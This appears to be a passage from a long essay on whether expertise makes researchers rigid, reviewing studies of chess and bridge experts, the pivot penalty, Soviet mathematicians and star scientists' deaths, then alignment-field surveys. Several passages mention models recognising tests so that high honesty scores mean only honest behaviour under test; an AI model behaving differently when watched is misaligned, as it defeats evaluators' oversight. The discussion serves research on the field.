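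Here the less knowledgeable people did do better, and since both groups scored equally on the neutral puzzles, they probably weren't just better at word games. But the experiment was small, and "high knowledge" meant getting at least 15 of 45 baseball questions right, so these were fans, not experts. Wiley also designed the puzzles to mislead. The results show that knowledge can send people in the wrong direction, but not how often it does so on problems that weren't designed to mislead.

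Novices can also outperform experts in ways that don't harm the experts' work. Wiley cites studies in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately than less experienced colleagues but remembered less of the exact information they had read. Experts organise information by its meaning, so they do worse on tests of exact memory.

### Bartenders, waitresses and tilted glasses

*The Price of Expertise* (Hecht and Proffitt, 1995) reported what became a well-known example of experience making people worse at a task. Participants were shown a drawing of a tilted glass and asked to draw the water's surface. The correct line is horizontal however far the glass tilts, but many adults draw it sloping. Hecht and Proffitt suspected that people who carry drinks for a living would do especially badly, because they avoid spills by watching the liquid's position relative to the rim rather than the ground.

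They tested 120 people in Munich, in six groups of 20, and counted a line as correct if it was within 5 degrees of horizontal. Among the non-students, 32.5% of waitresses and bartenders got it right, compared with 52.5% of housewives and bus drivers. Nearly all of that gap came from the men, as eight bartenders drew a correct line compared with 15 bus drivers. Five waitresses and six housewives drew one, though the waitresses' errors did grow with their years in the job. Some people would not believe that the liquid's surface stays level until the experimenter demonstrated it.

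Two years later, Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997), in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, found the opposite in North America. They compared bartenders, waiters and waitresses with salespeople and clerical workers of equivalent age, gender and education. The people who served drinks were more accurate on both versions of the task.

Both studies were small, so Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, returned to Munich's Oktoberfest with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan. They recruited 407 people in Germany and analysed the answers of 370. Of the servers and bartenders, 59.0% drew a correct line, compared with 51.2% of the students and bus drivers. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to Hecht and Proffitt's. The sample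 gave a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The replication was imperfect because 153 of the 170 people without experience whose answers counted were students, as the team managed to recruit few bus drivers. But Tenney and colleagues also cast doubt on the original explanation, because the servers they watched seemed more concerned with delivering heavy mugs quickly than with avoiding spills. Serving drinks probably makes little or no difference to performance on this task, so the task should no longer count as evidence that expertise makes people inflexible. Tenney and colleagues list Dane's 2010 article among those that cited the original result without mentioning Vasta's.

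### People who only feel like experts

The chess experiments did not show why someone would continue with a method after bad news about it, as Mira did. Some psychologists think feeling like an expert is enough to make people stubborn, even without relevant training.

In Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire*, the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino describes an experiment in which working adults chose between two hypothetical investments and then took a general-knowledge test. Some got easy questions, such as which country Toronto is in, to make them feel like experts, and others got hard ones. When the experimenters told everyone that their investment had done badly, those who had answered the easy questions were less willing to switch.

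Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) suggest in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that society allows experts to be somewhat dogmatic, so people who feel like experts think they have earned the right to be. In one of their experiments, which Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult test.

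Comparing an easy test with a hard one leaves it unclear whether the easy test made people more stubborn or the hard one made them doubt themselves. In the investment experiment, switching also may not have been the better choice, since one bad spell is weak evidence of how a fund will do next. Neither experiment can show entrenchment in the sense used here, because answering trivia questions isn't training. At most, they suggest that status could make trained people even less willing to change.

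Gino also describes a study of real experts, published as Staats, KC and Gino (2018), *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News*. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about unapproved uses of drug-eluting stents, mesh tubes that hold an artery open and slowly release a drug. More experienced cardiologists were more likely to keep using the stents, and their colleagues tended to follow them. The data covered 146,998 procedures by 399 cardiologists in Pennsylvania, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Resisting change even in the face of negative news*.

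The sample is impressive, but the study is observational, and experienced doctors may have had good reasons to think that a general warning did not apply to some of their patients. Also, after other researchers questioned the data in several of Gino's papers, some of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that documents who collected the data for each study. The stent paper's listing there isn't evidence that anything is wrong with it, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on Gino's two results until other teams have repeated them.

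### Were these people still experts?

Bilalić and colleagues object that most of these studies did not test experts in their own field. They argue that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. Similarly, serving drinks doesn't make people experts in drawing water levels, and knowing a lot about baseball doesn't make them experts in word puzzles. In their view, the studies show that experts have difficulty moving to a related field, which doesn't justify concluding that they are inflexible in their own.

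The objection is a good one against the general claim that expertise makes people rigid, but it applies less easily to the tax study, in which practitioners read about tax law and then solved tax problems. It also depends on how a field is defined. Tax law changes all the time, so coping with new rulings is part of a tax practitioner's expertise.

For alignment, the objection may make the studies more useful. If alignment differs from the work people trained for, experiments on moving to a related field are the right ones to look at, and chess experiments are less relevant. We would then need to know how different alignment is from that work.

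### Is alignment a changed game?

Suppose a machine-learning engineer has learned to trust held-out data, the examples kept back from training to test the finished model. In ordinary machine learning, a better score on these examples is good evidence of progress, because nothing leads the model to treat them differently from the cases it will meet in use. The engineer then moves into alignment and uses the same procedure to measure honesty. The code and vocabulary are the same, but if the model recognises the test, a high score may mean only that it behaves honestly in tests. The task has changed deeply but looks almost the same, and changes of this kind gave the bridge experts more trouble than they gave the novices.

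Mathematicians could have a similar problem. In pure mathematics, they can choose assumptions for the interesting theorems that follow, but a theorem about AI systems helps only if its assumptions are close enough to true of some system that people will build. A mathematician who keeps choosing assumptions for their interest might prove something elegant about an agent that will never exist. But a mathematician may also study unrealistic agents deliberately, as a first step towards more realistic ones.

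Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, lists conditions that make experts especially likely to go wrong just outside their field, including shared vocabulary that hides different causes, pressure to judge quickly, and delayed feedback. Alignment shares much of its vocabulary with machine learning, and its feedback is often slow. But the paper is theoretical, with no new data, and its claim that experts reliably do worse than novices in such cases is too strong, since the bridge experts stayed ahead of the novices even after the rules changed.

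Late feedback may be the most important item on Mars's list, because people usually change an unsuitable method once they can see it failing. A bridge player who bids by the old rules soon starts losing, but the engineer with the honesty test may see only good scores even if the test no longer works.

The analogy would fail if the change from machine learning to alignment were mostly superficial, as it probably is for some work. Training a linear probe or filtering a dataset takes much the same skill whether the aim is safety or accuracy, so an experienced engineer should be better at it.

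It would also fail for people who have worked on alignment long enough to become experts in it. The bridge players met the new rules during an experiment, whereas alignment researchers can spend years learning their field, and some have never done research on anything else. The chess experiments are a better guide to these researchers. They could still be entrenched, but in methods they learned in alignment rather than ones they brought from elsewhere.

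Novices are also a poor comparison, because a person with no technical training can't do most alignment research, whereas anyone can attempt a word puzzle. The realistic alternative to a machine-learning engineer is usually someone trained in another field, such as a mathematician or a security specialist, who will have different blind spots. The most useful comparison would be between experts from two neighbouring fields given the same new task, but none of these experiments included one.

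In bridge, everyone knows which rules have changed, but alignment researchers disagree about what has changed in their field. Theorists and experimenters may each think the other group is still working on the old version of the problem.

### Training that makes people more flexible

Some researchers think expertise need not make people rigid. In *Developing Adaptive Expertise for Navigating New Terrain*, Grotzer, Forshaw and Gonzalez distinguish classical expertise, deep knowledge of one domain, from adaptive expertise, the ability to think flexibly and learn new domains. They accept that classical expertise can harden into routine. But early research described adaptive experts as people who know why their field's procedures work and can therefore modify them or invent new ones. Later definitions added habits of self-monitoring, such as asking which patterns one might be missing because one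 expects to see others.

Grotzer and colleagues cite research in which expert scientists revised their theories more flexibly in response to data. But not all experts were flexible, and some novices were flexible without knowing the field in depth.

Bilalić and colleagues, who also think expertise brings flexibility, point out that even highly automatic skills stay under the expert's control. Experienced typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and expert table tennis players can adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. But these are small corrections within a familiar task, and making them is much easier than recognising that the task itself has changed.

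Adaptive expertise is more informative when applied to the engineer with the honesty test. One engineer may have learned to use held-out data routinely, while another learned that it works only if the model behaves the same way on the test as it does elsewhere. Both may have the same degree and ten years of experience, but only the second has an obvious reason to worry when models start to recognise tests.

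Calling people adaptive after they have adapted doesn't explain why they adapted, so the concept of adaptive expertise is useful only if researchers can measure it before the task changes. As with the chess grandmasters, it is also hard to tell whether training made these people flexible or they were flexible to begin with.

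## What publication records show about scientists who change direction

The experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and nobody's career depended on the result. Publication records cover decades of work by millions of scientists. They can show how scientists fare when they leave a familiar topic, and how they respond when the topic changes around them. They don't record what anyone was thinking, so evidence about rigid thinking has to come indirectly, from what scientists do after events they did not choose, such as the retraction of a paper, the fall of a government or the death of a colleague.

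### Measuring a change of direction

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), examined 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They gave each paper a pivot size, a score from 0 to 1 for how far it departs from its author's earlier work. The score depends on which journals the author cites. Hill and colleagues worked out what share of the references in the author's papers from the previous three years went to each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two lists:

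pivot size = 1 − (p · n) / (|p| × |n|)

Here p is the list of past shares and n is the list of new shares. The product p · n is the sum, over all journals, of the past share times the new share. |p| is the square root of the sum of the squared past shares, and |n| is the same for the new shares. The fraction is called the cosine of the two lists. It equals 1 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the lists have no journal in common.

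Suppose that 80% of an author's past references went to journal A, 20% to journal B and none to journal C. In the new paper, none go to A, half go to B and half to C. The dot product p · n is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.1. The lengths of p and n are √0.68 ≈ 0.825 and √0.5 ≈ 0.707, and their product is about 0.583. The cosine is therefore 0.1 / 0.583 ≈ 0.17, and the pivot size is about 0.83, which is large even though the author still cites one familiar journal.

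A very large pivot could also be an error, if the database has merged two people with the same name. Hill and colleagues therefore checked ten authors with pivots above 0.95 against CVs and online profiles, and found that all ten of the unusual papers were theirs.

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, meaning those closest to the researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. This fall in average impact as pivots get larger is called the pivot penalty. It appears in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the decades. It also appears among inventors in a parallel analysis of 1.7 million US patents.

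Pivot size measures the distance between two bodies of literature, not a change of mind. If Mira gave up sparse coding for linear probes, she would probably keep citing the same venues, and her pivot size would be close to zero. The score may also work badly for AI research in general, because much of it appears on a single preprint server and the database treats a preprint series as one venue. Even a move from agent foundations to AI control could look small. A research group that wanted to score its own papers would need a finer measure.

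### Whether moving causes the loss

A good part of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% seems to reflect who pivots, rather than what pivoting does to them. People who pivot a lot may differ from people who don't, since some move because their old work was going badly and others write on many topics without going deep into any. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty shrank a lot but remained. A large pivot therefore probably cuts a given researcher's chance of a hit by less than the 70% that the raw gap implies.

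Comparing researchers with themselves also leaves the question open, since they may choose to move just when they have run out of good ideas. To study moves prompted by something unrelated to how well the researchers were doing, Hill and colleagues used retractions as a natural experiment. They identified 13,455 retracted papers by matching a public list of retractions to their database. When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists who had been building on it lose part of the basis for their work. These scientists moved further from their earlier topics than comparable colleagues did, and the impact of their new papers fell.

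Many of the scientists affected by retractions had spent years on a line of work, yet they changed direction when a result they had relied on was publicly retracted. Chess experts similarly avoided the familiar move in positions where it was a blunder. The retraction result doesn't show how scientists behave when an approach weakens slowly without a journal announcing it, which is the more common situation in alignment.

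Retractions are an imperfect experiment, though, because a scientist who relied on a retracted paper has also lost some finished work and perhaps some reputation by association. Either loss could reduce citations to their next papers, whatever the topic.

The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new topic rather than driving them away from an old one. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020. They list three researchers whose COVID-19 papers had pivot sizes of 0.95, 0.51 and 0.18. COVID-19 papers attracted many citations overall, but those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the topic attracted fewer. Nobody had years of experience with the new disease, but experience with something close to it still helped.

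Scientists' move into pandemic research is probably the nearest large-scale parallel to alignment, where the problem also became urgent faster than universities could train people to work on it. It suggests that newcomers from neighbouring fields will have more impact at first than those from distant ones. But a pandemic rewards speed, and scientists had only months to learn the subject.

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report an outside review of an earlier version of the study. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the result but thought Hill and colleagues had not examined the benefits of pivoting closely enough. The reviewer also suggested that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the rewards of a pivot might arrive at a different time from those of ordinary work. A paper that brings an unfamiliar method into a field could well take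 longer to find readers.

The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals, and the penalty remained. Measured that way, only 5% of papers have a pivot size above 0.5. The team prefers journals because the field labels in such databases are often wrong. They also got similar results when they compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work instead of just the previous three years.

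### Why movers might lose out

The penalty could arise because movers do worse work, or because other people treat good work by newcomers less well. If movers do worse work, scientists who stay put are using their comparative advantage. But if the problem is how newcomers' work is treated, staying is a response to incentives, and the field may be losing something.

Commentators have mostly preferred the second reading. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blames the incentive structure of science, arguing that it punishes scientists who want to explore. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* summarises an editorial in Nature, which published the study. The editorial also treats the penalty as something to fix and calls on institutions to encourage people to explore new fields. But neither piece shows that incentives cause the penalty.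 When a chemist's first economics paper attracts few citations, the usual reason may be that the paper is weak.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to be admitted if they came from another discipline. People at that stage have hardly any expertise to lose, and few have become set in their ways or built a reputation they would have to leave behind. Some of the disadvantage of changing discipline must therefore have other causes, such as missing training or doubts among the people who select applicants.

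A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline removed roughly three quarters of the penalty. This may be because selectors distrust outsiders until an insider vouches for them. Applicants who can get such a letter may also have already done some work in the new field and be better prepared. The researchers call this result only suggestive.

The outsiders who were admitted were less likely to graduate than their classmates and no more likely to produce exceptional research. This makes prejudice a less likely explanation for the whole penalty, because if selectors were turning away good outsiders, those they admitted had to meet a higher standard and should have done better than their classmates. Departments may have given them less support, but the difficulty of learning a new discipline is at least as plausible an explanation.

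Entrenchment could even cause part of the penalty. People who keep using their old methods in a new field would produce weaker work, much as the experienced tax practitioners did when a familiar rule no longer applied. Citation counts can't separate this effect from ordinary inexperience.

### When staying put is reasonable

If changing direction really does make a researcher's work less successful, staying with a familiar approach may be a good decision even when a better one exists. Taken at face value, the raw figures imply that someone who expects to write 100 more papers would get about seven hits by staying close to their earlier work and about two by making a large pivot every time. The pivots would be worthwhile only if each hit in the new areas were more than three times as valuable as a hit in the familiar one.

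This overstates how much a researcher loses by switching, because the difference within one person's work is much smaller than the difference between people. If a particular researcher's true rates were 5.5% and 4.5%, a hit in the new area would need to be only about 22% more valuable to make up for the lower rate. In alignment, the difference in value between two lines of work could easily be larger than that, since a safeguard that holds up when a model is actively working against it may be worth many that don't.

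The penalty is probably also temporary. Pivot size compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so someone who moves to a new field and stays there soon has small pivots again. The penalty therefore applies mainly to the period just after a move, and a researcher with 30 years left has more time to make up for it than one with five. An older researcher could then have sound reasons not to move, even if others would blame an ageing mind. A researcher who expects AI to change everything within a few years has a similar reason not to spend two of them learning mathematics.

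So the pivot penalty makes a researcher's decision to keep her old approach weaker evidence that her training has narrowed her view. But the penalty doesn't justify every decision to stay. A small change of method takes far less retraining than a change of discipline, and Mira's colleague built the probe in an afternoon.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Hill and colleagues studied researchers who changed direction. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), used an unusual event in the history of mathematics to study whether deep expertise helps or hinders researchers who stay where they are while their field changes.

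Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and kept them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. As the Soviet system collapsed from 1989 onwards, decades of their results quickly became available elsewhere. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet colleague, Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

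Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, and less so in others. When their results reached everyone else, some subfields suddenly started moving fast while others continued much as before, a difference that no Western mathematician had caused.

Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They classed mathematicians as specialists if they had published in only one of 33 subfields before the Soviet Union collapsed, and as generalists if their work was among the most widely spread across subfields. The bar for a generalist was not very high, since someone who had split ten papers equally between two subfields would just about qualify.

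The researchers used a triple-difference design, which removes other explanations in three steps:

1. They compared each person's output before and after the collapse, so that people who were always productive did not distort the result.
2. They compared the change among specialists with the change among generalists, which removes anything that affected all mathematicians alike, such as the growth in the number of journals.
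3. They compared that gap in fast-moving subfields with the same gap in slow-moving ones. This removes anything that changed the fortunes of specialists and generalists everywhere in the 1990s.

Output here means the number of papers plus the citations they later received. In slow-moving subfields, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to that of generalists. In fast-moving subfields, the ratio of specialists' output to generalists' was about 83% higher than in the slow ones, which means that specialists there gained about 43% on generalists (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43).

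The table puts the estimates on one scale, with the change for generalists in slow-moving subfields set at 100.

| | Slow-moving subfields | Fast-moving subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

The specialists' advantage in fast-moving subfields comes mostly from generalists doing worse there. Specialists in those subfields did about 16% better than specialists in slow-moving ones, while generalists did 37% worse than generalists in slow-moving ones.

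The result holds up well. The groups were on similar trends before the collapse, and the pattern is the same for the most highly cited papers. Soviet mathematicians who emigrated might have competed with locals for jobs, so Teodoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis using only authors in Japan, where there is no record of such immigration, and found the same pattern.

Specialists were quicker than others to take up the Soviet results, presumably because they already knew which problems in their subfield were open and could see which ones the new results would help with. This is evidence against the idea that specialising makes people rigid, and it agrees with the chess experiments, in which the strongest players were the most flexible.

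Some of the specialists' gain may have come from having more collaborators rather than from insight. Their number of collaborators rose by up to 46% compared with generalists, again relative to the slow-moving subfields. Generalists may have produced less partly because good collaborators now preferred specialists. If so, specialising would still improve a scientist's career prospects, but the difference in output would be weaker evidence about how well either group was thinking.

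Teodoridis and colleagues recalculated how widely each scientist published over time and found no significant shift, even though generalists in fast-moving subfields had a reason to narrow their focus. These generalists may have been stuck in their habits, or they may have judged that it was too late to catch up with people who had spent ten years on one subfield. The records are consistent with both explanations.

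### Which kind of field alignment is

Alignment moves fast, but Teodoridis and colleagues warn against concluding from a field's speed that its specialists have nothing to worry about. The Soviet results added to what mathematicians already knew without making earlier theorems false. The researchers contrast this with what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a scientific revolution, in which a discovery challenges the foundations of a field, as Einstein's physics did to Newton's. In a revolution, specialists' methods may stop giving them any advantage, and Kuhn thought specialists were the most likely to resist the change.

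Alignment has changes of both kinds, often within the same agenda. The release of a new open-weight model is like the arrival of a box of Soviet papers, because an interpretability specialist can apply familiar tools to it at once and will usually learn more from it than a newcomer would. The discovery that models can often recognise tests is more like a revolution for evaluators, because skill at writing test questions is little help when a model recognises them.

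Even then, some of the old expertise keeps its value. An evaluator who knows which steps in making a weapon are hard still knows that after models learn to recognise tests. Because the same person can gain from one change and lose from another, asking whether alignment is fast-moving is too coarse. It would be better to ask whether the latest results give a particular researcher's methods more to work on or remove a reason for trusting those methods.

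Alignment results are also harder to check than the Soviet theorems, which came with proofs that any specialist could check. It can take a year of argument to establish whether a new result has undermined an old method or merely exposed a flaw in one experiment. Specialists in the old method are well placed to spot real flaws in such experiments, but they also have the most to lose if the experiment was sound, so their objections are harder to judge than a mathematician's.

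The study also compares people who were already specialists or generalists, so it provides little evidence about whether a generalist should become a specialist, or whether an organisation facing a new problem should hire a specialist instead of retraining its staff.

### When a star scientist dies

Studies from 1978, 1991 and 1995 found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. People still often quote, as if it were established fact, the physicist Max Planck's claim that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because the opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with the idea.

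Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin mention those tests in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) and ask a related question about ordinary science: what happens to a research topic when its most prominent scientist dies?

The researchers started from 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly. For each of the 452, the researchers took the papers from the last five years of life on which the scientist was the senior author. They then used a tool that finds articles with similar content to collect the work most closely related to each paper. They counted each collection as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields with about 76 articles each on average by the time of the death.

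For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields in the same way around stars who were still alive. They matched these with the subfields of stars who had died, using the original paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the star's age. The two sets followed similar trends until the deaths and then diverged.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. These non-collaborators wrote almost 90% of the papers to begin with, so their smaller percentage increase made up for the collaborators' missing papers within five years.

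The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the increase came from experienced scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before and had mostly made their careers in other topics. They worked on the subfield's central questions but cited newer work and more work from outside the subfield.

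These established scientists entered an unfamiliar subfield and wrote highly cited papers there, which seems to contradict the pivot penalty. Both results can be true because the penalty is an average over everyone who pivots, and the people who entered after a death chose a favorable time to do so. These subfields are also so small that entering one might be only a modest pivot.

### Gatekeeping or rigid thinking?

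The study measures what other people did once the star was gone, so it doesn't show that the stars had become rigid and were holding their subfields back. Outsiders could have stayed away because competing with a star looked hopeless, even if that star was open to new ideas.

Deliberate gatekeeping seems to explain little of the effect, because too few of the 452 stars held gatekeeping positions to have kept outsiders out of thousands of subfields. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals.

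Azoulay and colleagues think instead that a star's mere presence discouraged people from entering. After a star's death, work by outsiders rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars, but only about 4% in those of the less cited ones. Indirect control by a star's allies may matter too. Outside work rose by about 14% where few or none of a leading star's collaborators had sat on funding panels, but did not rise where more of them had. Outsiders also entered close-knit subfields, and those that had settled on a narrow set of ideas, less often, although these differences could be due to chance. All of these comparisons are correlations, because the subfields also differed in other ways.

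In the study, the effect of a star's death on their subfield came mainly from stars who died younger. For older stars, it was small and uncertain. This fits badly with the idea that scientists become rigid as they age, and with Planck's remark, which implies that the deaths of the oldest stars should free their subfields most. Perhaps older stars had already begun to withdraw, so less changed when they died. Either way, the deaths seem to have mattered more because they removed powerful competitors than because they removed stubborn ones.

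The largest increases did come in subfields where the star's own programme had been losing momentum. This is the study's best hint that some stars had held on to a fading approach. But a programme can also lose momentum because its leader is ill or the easy results are used up, even if the leader is open to new ideas. A test for rigid thinking would have to examine whether stars took up good ideas from outside while they were alive.

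A field can therefore resist new ideas even if nobody in it is entrenched. This happens when outsiders sensibly decide not to challenge the leading group and its members sensibly decide to build on what the group knows. Alignment could be vulnerable to this because it is small, a few organisations provide much of its money and its access to the most capable models, and some agendas are defined mainly by who leads them. If a leader in such an agenda retired and outsiders then revived it with other methods, that alone would not be evidence that the leader's training had been the obstacle.

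Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about applying their results outside the life sciences. They expect insiders to keep more control in fields that depend on expensive equipment, which describes research on frontier models, and less in fields where people work alone, which describes some of alignment theory. They add that a dominant group may be good for a young field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. The outsiders also did not publish more in total, but wrote these papers instead of others they would have written elsewhere, so Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science gained, even in biomedicine.

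### Being cited and being right

All three studies judge work largely by its citations, which can't show whether a better option existed. Scientists cite papers that are useful for their own work, so if they are all following the same mistaken approach, a paper that advances it will be cited often. The retraction analysis depends on cases like this, in which thousands of scientists built on papers that later turned out to be unreliable. Until then, their citations counted in those papers' favour.

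Citation counts also can't establish whether a researcher was right to leave an approach. Suppose an alignment theorist gives up a formal model of agents for experiments on language models, and her new papers attract few citations. She may have made a mistake, or she may have seen before the rest of the field that the formal model was leading nowhere. Citations to her former colleagues' papers would show only that people still read them. We also can't know how many papers she would have written if she had stayed.

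This problem is smallest in mathematics, where a cited theorem is very likely to be true, though it can still belong to a line of work that someone should have dropped. In biomedicine, researchers eventually learn whether a treatment works in patients. But Mira could publish ten well-cited papers on sparse coding before anyone learns whether her features can be used to detect when a capable model is lying.

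## Surveys of who works on which alignment agenda

Surveys could record what alignment researchers trained in, why they chose their agenda and what would make them leave it, which citation counts don't show. Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares researchers' training with their agendas. Headcounts group researchers by agenda but don't list their degrees, and opinion surveys mostly group them by employer. The closest available evidence is in the application records of the MATS fellowship, which show what skills mentors in different areas look for.

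### How many people work on each agenda

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active organisations employ about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. It puts each organisation in one category. Adding up the entries gives about 122 full-time equivalents in interpretability and 100 in evaluations, but only eight in agent foundations. The Alignment Research Center, which does other theoretical work, adds four, so organisations devoted to theory employ about 2% of the total.

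These figures are the analyst's rough, intuitive guesses for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also works on oversight and other problems. Theorists at organisations with a mixed programme aren't counted as theorists.

The total also depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Arb Research estimates that one agenda, adjusting models by repeatedly correcting their output, has more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", because most big AI companies have teams doing it. That is almost as many as the other count gives for the whole field. Neither count records what anyone studied.

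### What MATS mentors look for

According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers. Applicants could tick several tracks. Of the 2,203, 1,683 ticked empirical and 687 ticked theory, so at least 167 ticked both. Of the people who received offers, 36 had ticked theory, but some of them may have gone to work with an empirical mentor.

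Applicants' skills are more informative than the boxes they ticked. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* uses logistic regression to estimate how applicants' scores for research skills, mathematics, software engineering, machine-learning engineering and soft skills each affected their odds of appearing on at least one mentor's ranked list. The table converts two results into odds ratios. A ratio of 3.2 means that an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher had 3.2 times the odds of appearing on a list, if the other scores were equal.

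| Area | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor | Odds ratio for mathematics | Odds ratio for software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 604 | 41 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 699 | 60 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Control and oversight | 627 | 59 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Mathematical skill helped applicants a lot in interpretability and hardly at all elsewhere. The exact ratios are uncertain, because few applicants made the lists and only about half had complete scores. But if the pattern is real, new interpretability fellows will be better at mathematics than new evaluators before either group has done any research at MATS.

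MATS also favours applicants who have already done similar work. According to MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, research skills make up half of an empirical applicant's total score. MATS multiplies that part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. On a 100-point scale, an applicant who scored 80 for research skills would get 40 points towards the total with directly relevant experience, but 24 with distant experience. About 40% of the empirical applicants who passed the first screening got through this stage.

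The analysts found that changing the multipliers would hardly improve predictions of which applicants mentors would rank. This shows that mentors also prefer relevant experience, but not that people with it later do better research. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations of fellows (MATS, 2026).

All of this is selection, and it probably continues when fellows look for jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads, and funders in late 2025 and describes hiring in the field as "hyper-selective".

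None of these analyses compares degree subject with agenda. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the level of applicants' degrees but not the subject. A high mathematics score does not show that an applicant studied mathematics, since a physicist or an engineer could also have one.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk before and after reading a short, randomly assigned article.

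The safety researchers knew the safety terms better than the other experts did, and the machine-learning terms slightly less well. They also agreed less with the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 among academics.

However, safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, or at most ten people, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their average ratings for the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Field did not ask about degree subject or research agenda, so a theorist and an evaluator would both count as safety researchers.

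Field found that 15% of the participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" well agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest. This difference may look like a sign of entrenchment. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come first.

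The articles also had little effect on anyone's opinions. Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs, but a five-minute excerpt is unlikely to change an expert's mind anyway. To test for rigidity, Field would have needed to show people evidence strong enough to sway a flexible person.

### What researchers thought of the field in 2024

The most detailed survey of alignment researchers is now more than two years old. In 2024, AE Studio recruited about 125 of them, mainly through posts on two web forums, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. The company asked about their personality, their moral values and how promising they found different approaches, and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

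Respondents to AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by methods for controlling how models behave. They were less enthusiastic about having AI systems solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory. MATS reported a similar ranking among its applicants and mentors for summer 2024. In the 2025 headcounts, far more people work on evaluations and interpretability than on theory. Researchers may choose the work they find most promising, or they may come to think well of the work they do. AE Studio's write-up doesn't compare respondents' ratings with their own agenda or training, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

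Most of the same respondents did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human-level generality, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 55% wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. Some wrote that the field was small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers, but AE Studio used a language model to summarise the written answers and does not report how many respondents said this.

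These respondents seem able to imagine alternatives. But saying that a field is too narrow is easier than giving up one's own approach, and someone could sincerely want more variety while expecting others to provide it.

AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. If so, incentives would explain the preference, rather than rigid thinking. AE Studio has a stake in this question because it works on neglected approaches and argues that they deserve more support.

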